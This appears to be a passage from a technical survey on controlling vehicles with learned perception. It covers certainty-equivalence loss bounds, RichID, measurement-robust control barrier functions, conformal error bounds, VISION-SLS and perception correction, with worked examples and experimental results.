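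### When a learned sensor has a squared loss

The sensor problem has a linear loss because of its peak cost. If the designer instead minimizes an average quadratic cost and the map estimates the full state, certainty equivalence has a squared loss here too. The derivation below is not a theorem from Dean and Recht or from Mania and colleagues. Mania and colleagues do use a special case of its main identity, for policies that multiply the state by a fixed matrix.

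Let the designer know A and B, and let the disturbances have mean zero and be independent over time. The matrix P satisfies the Riccati equation

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

and the optimal input is K*x, with K* = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. Completing the square in u shows that, for any input chosen before the next disturbance is known,

E[xᵀQx + uᵀRu + x⁺ᵀPx⁺] = E[xᵀPx] + E[(u − K*x)ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)(u − K*x)] + E[wᵀPw]

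The last term is the optimal average cost J*. Now add this equation over many steps and divide by their number. Each xᵀPx on the right cancels the x⁺ᵀPx⁺ of the step before, except at the two ends. If the state stays bounded, the ends have no effect on the long-run average, so for any policy π

J(π) − J* = average of E[(u − K*x)ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)(u − K*x)]

A certainty-equivalent controller applies u = K*(x + e), where e is now the error in the estimate of the full state. The difference u − K*x is therefore K*e, and

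J(π) − J* = average of E[eᵀMe], with M = K*ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)K*

If the length of e never exceeds ε, the loss is at most ‖M‖ε². This holds whether or not the errors are random, independent or centred on zero, and however they depend on the state. Since no controller can have a cost below J*, a robust design can improve on certainty equivalence by at most ‖M‖ε².

In the loop x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with equal weights, M is 1.86. If the disturbances have variance 1 and the map has a constant error of 0.1, the average cost rises by 0.0186, or about 1%, and the average position shifts by 0.13. Halving the error halves the shift and reduces the extra cost to a quarter.

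A small change in the inputs raises the cost of some steps and lowers the cost of others, and these changes cancel to first order in the average cost. They do not cancel in a peak cost, because the worst disturbances and the worst errors push the vehicle in the same direction at the same time.

The condition that the state stays bounded is essential. Suppose the error in the same loop is proportional to the state. If e = −0.1x, the average cost rises by about 1.2%, and if e = −0.5x, it rises by 67%. If e = −0.75x, the loop is unstable and the average cost is infinite.

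If the map is accurate only within a region, a designer who uses an average cost must therefore still prove that the vehicle stays there. The proof uses peak gains and requires a limit on the size of the disturbances, which rules out Gaussian ones. The designer can use a worst-case calculation to establish that the errors stay small, and the quadratic formula to calculate how much they add to the average cost.

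Most cameras do not measure the full state. If the map estimates only position, the controller needs a filter to estimate velocity, and the filter can amplify the error. A drone that computes its velocity from two positions 0.1 seconds apart could be wrong by 1 metre per second if the two estimates are off by 5 centimetres in opposite directions. The error in the state estimate remains proportional to ε, so the loss is still of order ε², but with a larger constant. If the map's error changes slowly from place to place, most of it cancels when the drone subtracts one position from the other.

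### Accuracy along the controller's own path

The identity also shows that the loss depends on the map's average squared error over the states the vehicle visits. A rare large error adds little to the loss if it does not destabilize the loop, and in that case a uniform bound on the error is stronger than the designer needs.

Mhammedi, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Linear Quadratic Regulator from Nonlinear Observations*, build a learning method on this fact. Their controller receives images and has to learn both the dynamics and the decoder, which maps images to states. It observes its cost at each step but has no training sensor to label the images. They assume that each image determines the whole state and that the true decoder belongs to a known class of functions, such as a set of neural networks.

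The main difficulty is trajectory mismatch. A decoder that is accurate on average for the training runs may be inaccurate for the states that a new controller visits. Retraining the decoder on data collected with that controller changes the controller's behaviour, so the data are out of date again.

Their algorithm, RichID, works in three phases:

1. It applies random Gaussian inputs and trains a function to predict the past inputs from the present image. Because the inputs and the state are jointly Gaussian, the best prediction is a linear function of the true state, so this step recovers the state up to a linear change of coordinates.
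2. It treats the decoded states as true, estimates the dynamics and the cost by least squares, and computes the certainty-equivalent gain.
3. It learns a separate decoder for each time step. To learn the decoder for step t + 1, it runs the new controller up to step t with the decoders it already has, and then switches to random inputs.

The third phase avoids the circularity because the state at step t + 1 depends only on earlier decoders. The algorithm also learns the change in the state at each step and adds up these changes, which keeps the decoding error from growing exponentially with time. This approach requires the system to be stable without control.

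Let d_x and d_u be the numbers of state and input variables, and let F be a finite class of candidate decoders. To come within ω of the optimal average cost on a task of m steps, RichID needs at most

C(d_x + d_u)¹⁶ m⁴ ln|F| / ω⁶

training runs, where C depends on the system. The number of pixels does not appear in this bound, and the number of runs grows only polynomially with the dimension of the state. Mhammedi and colleagues contrast this with the exponential growth in Dean and Recht's bound.

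| | Uniform sampling | RichID |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Known, possibly unstable | Unknown, stable without control |
| Position labels | From a training sensor | None |
| What an image determines | Part of the state | The whole state |
| Assumption about the map | Smoothness | Membership of a known class |
| Where the map is accurate | Everywhere in a region | On average along the controller's path |
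| Cost | Peak | Average of squares |
| Length of the task | Unlimited | Fixed |

The bound can be large even though it grows polynomially. The drone has four state variables and two inputs, so (d_x + d_u)¹⁶ is about 2.8 trillion. The theorem doesn't cover the drone anyway, because an image does not show the drone's velocity and a double integrator is not stable without control.

Uniform sampling can have a faster rate than RichID in low dimensions. If the sensor error falls as T^(−1/(p+2)) and the loss is its square, the loss falls as T^(−2/(p+2)), ignoring logarithms. For p = 2, this is the inverse square root of the number of samples, whereas RichID's loss falls as the inverse sixth root of the number of runs. The two exponents are equal at p = 10. However, RichID solves a harder problem, since it has neither labels nor a model of the dynamics.

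Dean and Recht object that Mhammedi and colleagues do not address stability, because they consider only tasks of fixed length. Mhammedi and colleagues keep the state from growing too large by assuming a system that returns to rest on its own and by discarding any decoded state above a certain size. On an unstable system, the controller could still lose control of the vehicle on a rare run, even if the decoder's average error were small.

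Mhammedi and colleagues also prove that noise in the images can make learning much harder. In the methods above, each image determines the state or position exactly. Their example instead adds Gaussian noise to the observation itself in a one-dimensional, one-step problem with only two candidate decoders. Any algorithm may then need on the order of 2^((1/ω)^(2/3)) runs to learn a decoder with error ω. Ignoring constants, this is about 25 runs for ω = 0.1 and 3 million for ω = 0.01. The decoders become steeper as ω shrinks, so the result does not apply to a fixed, smooth map. Noise in Dean and Recht's position labels is much less harmful because the perception map can average it out over nearby images.

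## Error bounds for nonlinear systems and neural-network vision

The guarantees for linear systems rely on superposition, which means that a sensor error shifts the vehicle by the same amount whatever else the vehicle is doing. In a real car, the effect of an error depends on speed. If the heading estimate is off by 5 degrees, the car drifts sideways by about 9 centimetres for every metre it travels, so doubling the speed doubles the sideways drift per second. Dean and Recht's uniform error bound covers kernel regression but not the neural networks in most vision systems.

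Several newer methods extend the robust approach to nonlinear vehicles and neural networks. They differ mainly in whether designers assume the error bound or measure it on test data. None of these methods has a sub-optimality bound like Dean and Recht's, whose proof adds up linear responses.

### Safety filters that allow for measurement error

A safety filter sits between an ordinary controller and the motors. It passes on each safe command unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with the nearest safe command. The designer describes the safe region with a function ψ of the state that is positive inside the region, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a vehicle driving towards a wall, ψ can be the distance to the wall.

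In many vehicles, ψ changes over time at the rate ψ₀(x) + ψ₁(x)u, where ψ₀ is the rate without any input and ψ₁ is the effect of the input. The function ψ is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe region, some input satisfies

ψ₀(x) + ψ₁(x)u > −α(ψ(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Under this condition the vehicle may approach the edge, but only more and more slowly, and it cannot cross. Suppose that the input is the vehicle's speed towards the wall and α(ψ) = 0.5ψ. The filter then allows up to 2 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres, and half a metre per second at a distance of 1 metre.

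With a learned sensor, the filter has only the estimate x̂ = x + e. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for the error:

ψ₀(x̂) + ψ₁(x̂)u − ε(L₀ + L_α + L₁‖u‖) ≥ −α(ψ(x̂))

Here ε bounds the length of e and may differ from image to image. L₀, L₁ and L_α are the Lipschitz constants of ψ₀, ψ₁ and α(ψ(x)). The margin is the most the condition can change between the estimated and true states, so a command that passes this test is also safe at the true state.

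In the wall example, ψ₀ is 0 and ψ₁ is −1 everywhere, so L₀ and L₁ are zero and L_α is 0.5. If the estimated distance is 4 metres and ε is 1 metre, the filter allows up to 1.5 metres per second, which is the right limit for a wall 3 metres away.

The term L₁‖u‖ matters when the effect of an input depends on the state, as it does for a car whose heading estimate may be wrong. If εL₁ exceeds the size of ψ₁(x̂), a stronger input increases the uncertainty by more than it improves safety. The filter then has a safe command only if the condition already holds with no input.

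Dean and colleagues also work backwards from the filter to the accuracy that the perception map needs. The filter has a valid command throughout the safe region if the error bound at each state x is below

ε̄(x) = max{ ‖ψ₁(x)‖/(2L₁), (ψ₀(x) + α(ψ(x)))/(2(L₀ + L_α)) }

They combine this limit with an error bound of the form Lγ + σ/√n, where n is the number of training states within a distance γ of x. If ε̄(x) is larger than Lγ, the designer needs

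n > σ²/(ε̄(x) − Lγ)²

With Lγ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, a state that tolerates an error of 0.1 needs more than 100 training points nearby, while a state that tolerates 0.3 needs 5. The designer can therefore use the condition to decide where to concentrate the samples.

The safety theorem assumes that ε is valid throughout the safe region. Dean and colleagues connect it to kernel regression only through a pointwise bound, and they note that extending such a bound to a whole region is not trivial. They also assume that one image determines the entire state, including velocities.

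The implementation weakens the guarantee further. The filter is allowed to violate its condition at a high penalty, so it always produces a command, but that command may be unsafe. The Lipschitz constants come from the largest slopes between neighbouring grid points, so the true constants may be larger.

The test used a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. Kernel ridge regression, trained on 800 images, estimated the Segway's position and tilt from the view of a fixed camera. Dean and colleagues assumed an error bound ε of 0.2. From the same starting state, the Segway left the safe region with an ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound.

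This kind of filter changes each command as little as possible at that moment. Small changes can still add up to a long detour or prevent the vehicle from ever arriving, and the theorem does not rule out either outcome.

### Margins that grow on unfamiliar inputs

A fixed ε that is adequate for familiar scenes can be far too small for an obstacle or a kind of weather missing from the training data. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan keep the measurement-robust filter but recompute the margin for every reading, using a score U(z) that should be low for familiar readings and high for unfamiliar ones.

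They tried two scores. One measures how much the estimates disagree across a deep ensemble of five networks with different random starting weights. The other, SCOD, needs only one network. It compares how sensitive the network's output is to its weights at the new reading with a stored summary of that sensitivity over the training data.

To turn a score into a margin, the designer computes the ratio of error to score for each reading in a familiar calibration set. The designer fixes φ as the largest ratio and uses φU(z) as the margin during operation. In the racing-car test described below, SCOD's φ for distance was 0.037 metres per unit of score. Its average score on familiar data was 4.3, which gives a margin of 16 centimetres. Its average score on unfamiliar obstacles was about two and a half times as high, which gives a margin of about 40 centimetres.

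A reading with a score near zero and an ordinary error would make φ very large, so Yun and Azizan discard readings whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average. When they widened the limit to five standard deviations, the share of runs in which the car reached its goal fell from 96% to 28%.

The simulated one-tenth-scale car measured its surroundings with a laser scanner. The network was trained to locate small round obstacles, then tested on much larger squares, triangles and stars. Each filter was tested in 1,000 runs.

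| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided | Distance error within margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | No margin |
| Adaptive, SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% of steps |
| Adaptive, deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% of steps |

The ensemble's score often rose tenfold or more on the new obstacles, and the resulting margins left the car no acceptable way forward. SCOD's margins were small enough to drive with, but the true distance lay outside them at almost four out of five steps. That violates the premise of the safety theorem, so the theorem cannot explain the absence of collisions. The evidence for safety is the 1,000 collision-free runs, which put the collision rate for these obstacles below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

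In a second test, a four-legged robot used a colour camera. Its network had learned from clear scenes with a sphere, but the test scenes had a cube in simulated fog. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs with the ordinary filter and in none with the adaptive filters. The underlying controller steered the robot towards the obstacle and had no goal to reach, so this test does not show whether the robot can still do anything useful with the filter running.

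The method has no proved error bound in any region. It depends on the score being high whenever the error is large, so an unfamiliar image with a low score gets a small margin even if its error is large.

### Error bounds from held-out data

Conformal prediction turns a set of measured errors into a bound with a stated probability. Suppose a designer tests a perception map on nine images that were not in the training data, and the errors, in order of size, are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 30 centimetres. If a tenth image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth value, 12 centimetres.

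In general, with k measured errors and a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is the r-th smallest error, where

r = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

If r is larger than k, the method gives no finite bound. A 95% bound needs at least 19 errors, and a 99% bound needs at least 99.

The rule works for any network and any distribution of errors, but it does not limit how large the errors above the bound can be. In the example, the bound would still be 12 centimetres if the largest error were 30 metres. The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets. With nine independent errors, about 7% of calibration sets give a bound that holds for fewer than 60% of new images.

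The argument requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of the ten errors are equally likely. Feedback can violate this assumption, because earlier errors affect the controller's commands, which determine where the vehicle goes. If the vehicle stops where the map is inaccurate, the error can exceed the bound at every step, even if the bound holds at 95% of random positions.

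Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by calibrating each place separately. Their sensor is noisy, so repeated readings at one state give different errors. They lay a grid over the region, collect readings at every grid state and apply the conformal rule to each. Let Ē be the largest of the resulting bounds, and let ν be the largest distance from any state to the grid. At each fixed state in the region, with probability at least 1 − δ,

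‖e‖ ≤ Ē + (L_gL_ĥ + 1)ν

where L_g and L_ĥ are the Lipschitz constants of the sensor and the perception map. Between a state and its nearest grid state, the estimate can change by L_gL_ĥν and the true state by ν. This step also needs the noise to have the same distribution at both states.

The bound is therefore partly measured and partly assumed. The map can be a neural network, but a designer rarely knows L_g for a real camera. The method also needs a lot of data. Dividing a 10-metre square into 10-centimetre cells gives 10,000 states, and a 99% bound needs 99 readings at each, or nearly a million in total. Yang and colleagues assume that a simulator can supply them.

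The controller uses a measurement-robust filter that takes a reading, computes an input and holds it for a short time. If the sensor error is at most 20 centimetres and the vehicle moves at no more than 1 metre per second, then after 0.1 seconds the true position is within 30 centimetres of the last estimate. The filter uses this 30-centimetre bound as its ε.

The vehicle then stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ during one such interval and, if the noise in different intervals is independent, at least (1 − δ)ᵐ over m intervals. With δ = 0.01, the guarantee for a ten-second run of 100 intervals is only 37%. Raising it to 95% requires a δ of about 0.0005, which takes about 1,950 readings at every grid state instead of 99.

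Another remedy is to calibrate on whole environments instead of single images. If the designer records the largest error over all positions in each of 19 rooms, the largest of these 19 values bounds the error everywhere in a new room with 95% probability, as long as the rooms are exchangeable. This bound holds for any controller, because the worst error in a room does not depend on the vehicle's path. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive With Confidence*, calibrate large pretrained object detectors with a guarantee that holds even when the detectors' output changes the states a robot visits.

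Differences between a simulator and the real world need a separate allowance. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends robust conformal prediction, which widens the bound to cover a limited change in the distribution. If no event is more than 3 percentage points more or less likely in reality than in the simulator, a 98% bound from simulated images is still a 95% bound for real ones. The designer has to know the size of the change in advance. Yun and Azizan assume no such knowledge, so a stated percentage would have no meaning for unfamiliar readings. They therefore use the largest ratio of error to score instead of a conformal quantile.

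### Planning a path and its feedback together

VISION-SLS, a method by Leeman and colleagues, applies system level synthesis to nonlinear vehicles. It uses the error bound when planning the path, so that the vehicle can avoid places where its perception is poor. A safety filter, by contrast, reacts to the bound at the vehicle's present position.

The first step is to extract an approximately linear measurement of the state from each camera image. A network compresses the image's pretrained DINOv2 features into a few numbers, three for a car and five for a quadrotor. Leeman and colleagues train this network together with a matrix C so that its output is close to Cx, where x is the state. Setting C and the output to zero would satisfy this objective, so they add a reward for observability, which is high if a short sequence of outputs is enough to determine the state.

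The sensor error is the remaining difference between the network's output and Cx, and its bound b(x) is a polynomial fit to measured errors. In the car's task, an overhead camera views a parking lot with a nearly opaque patch in the middle, and b(x) is larger when the car is under the patch.

The optimizer then chooses a planned path and a set of feedback gains together. At each step, the controller applies the planned input plus a correction for every earlier difference between the actual and expected measurements. For small deviations the vehicle behaves almost linearly, so the optimizer can compute how far disturbances and sensor errors could push it from the plan. As with the peak gain, it adds up absolute effects, but it weights each sensor error by the bound b at the planned position. The result is a tube around the path that must stay entirely clear of obstacles.

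A path under the opaque patch has larger error bounds and hence a wider tube, so the optimizer favours a detour. A certainty-equivalent planner ignores these bounds and so gains nothing from a detour. In a simple test of this effect, a vehicle had to move 2 metres to a small target, and its measurements became more accurate off to one side. VISION-SLS moved the vehicle to that side first and then to the target, and reached it in every run. The certainty-equivalent controller missed the target in about 10% of runs.

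The safety proof assumes that b, with an allowance for the width of the tube, bounds the sensor error throughout the tube. It also assumes a bound on the error from treating the vehicle as linear near the plan. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds within the tube for the length of the plan.

| Task | State variables | Length of plan | Computing time | Success, VISION-SLS | Success, certainty-equivalent |
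|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better measurements to one side | 2 | 4 s | 1.2 s | 100% | 90.1% |
| Car, overhead camera | 4 | 4.5 s | 3.6 s | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Quadrotor, onboard camera | 10 | 5.25 s | 5.6 s | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid backflip, no camera | 59 | 0.6 s | 3.2 hours | 100% | 100% |
| Real ground robot, onboard camera | 5 | 12 s | 5.8 s | 3 of 3 runs | Not tested |

The computer does this work before the vehicle moves, and the feedback needs only a few multiplications per step. Certainty equivalence did as well as VISION-SLS on the humanoid because the sensor error had the same bound everywhere, so a detour could not reduce it. A third controller chose paths with good measurements but left no safety margin around them. It succeeded in 48% of the car's runs, 29% of the quadrotor's and 2% of the humanoid's.

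Calibrating b takes far less data than training the network. For the car, Leeman and colleagues compared b with the measured error at 500 random states. A bound calibrated on 50 points held at 91.4% of those states, one calibrated on 250 points held at 97.4%, and one calibrated on 500 points held at 99%. If failures were independent, 99% coverage would still leave at least one error above the bound in about a quarter of the car's 30-step runs. The car broke a constraint in only 1.6% of runs, presumably because the tube allows for an error as large as b at every step, so a single larger error rarely uses up the margin.

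Those violations may come from a low error bound, but they may also occur because the implementation leaves out the allowance for nonlinear motion that the proof requires. Leeman and colleagues justify the omission by saying that the tubes satisfied every constraint in their tests, which is inconsistent with the 1.6%. In *Seeing is Believing*, a conference version of the work, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues also report no observed violations.

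Leeman and colleagues also tested VISION-SLS on Yang and colleagues' laser-scanner task, using data from that group's code. VISION-SLS was safe in all runs, while Yang and colleagues had reported safety in 93% of theirs.

The optimizer minimizes a cost that combines the path, the control effort and the size of the tube. Its fast method for computing the feedback finds the optimum for a linear system without constraints. With constraints, the method is a heuristic, and Leeman and colleagues state that it has no optimality guarantee.

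### Correcting the estimate before the controller uses it

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra insert a correction between an existing perception module and an existing controller, so a designer can keep both. For each output of the perception module, the correction finds a set of states that could have produced it, picks the most dangerous one and gives the controller the measurements for that state. If the module reports a gap of 30 metres to the car ahead, and the true gap could be anywhere from 22 to 34 metres, the controller acts as if the gap were 22 metres.

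The correction runs a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, many times on the same input. Each run gives a slightly different state, and together these states make up the set. Miao, Darir and Mitra trained the network on 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from a simulator, in 20 kinds of weather.

They prove that the vehicle never leaves a given safe region if three assumptions hold. The controller must be safe with perfect perception, and the set must always contain the true state. It must also be possible to order states by danger so that any input that is safe in one state is safe in every less dangerous state.

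The last assumption suits braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for a gap of 22 metres also brakes hard enough for 30, but it does not suit steering. One of the paper's examples measures danger by the distance from the centre of the lane. A car near the left edge has to steer right, but the same command would take a car near the right edge out of its lane. If the set contains both positions, a controller that steers for the more dangerous one can cause an accident.

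Miao, Darir and Mitra tested the correction on cruise control with lane keeping in CARLA. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the learned perception module, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or outside the lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and kept all nine clear-weather scenarios safe. In the 33 scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, but this is a measured delay, with no bound for other roads or weather.

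In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the set did not always contain the true state, according to the logs. On separate test data it did so 91.2% of the time, so the theorem's main assumption is false for this network. The failures also depended on the controller. With the same roads, weather and trained network, the correction succeeded in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third. Different controllers take the car through different states, so a single figure for how often the set contains the true state does not predict how well the correction will work with a new controller.
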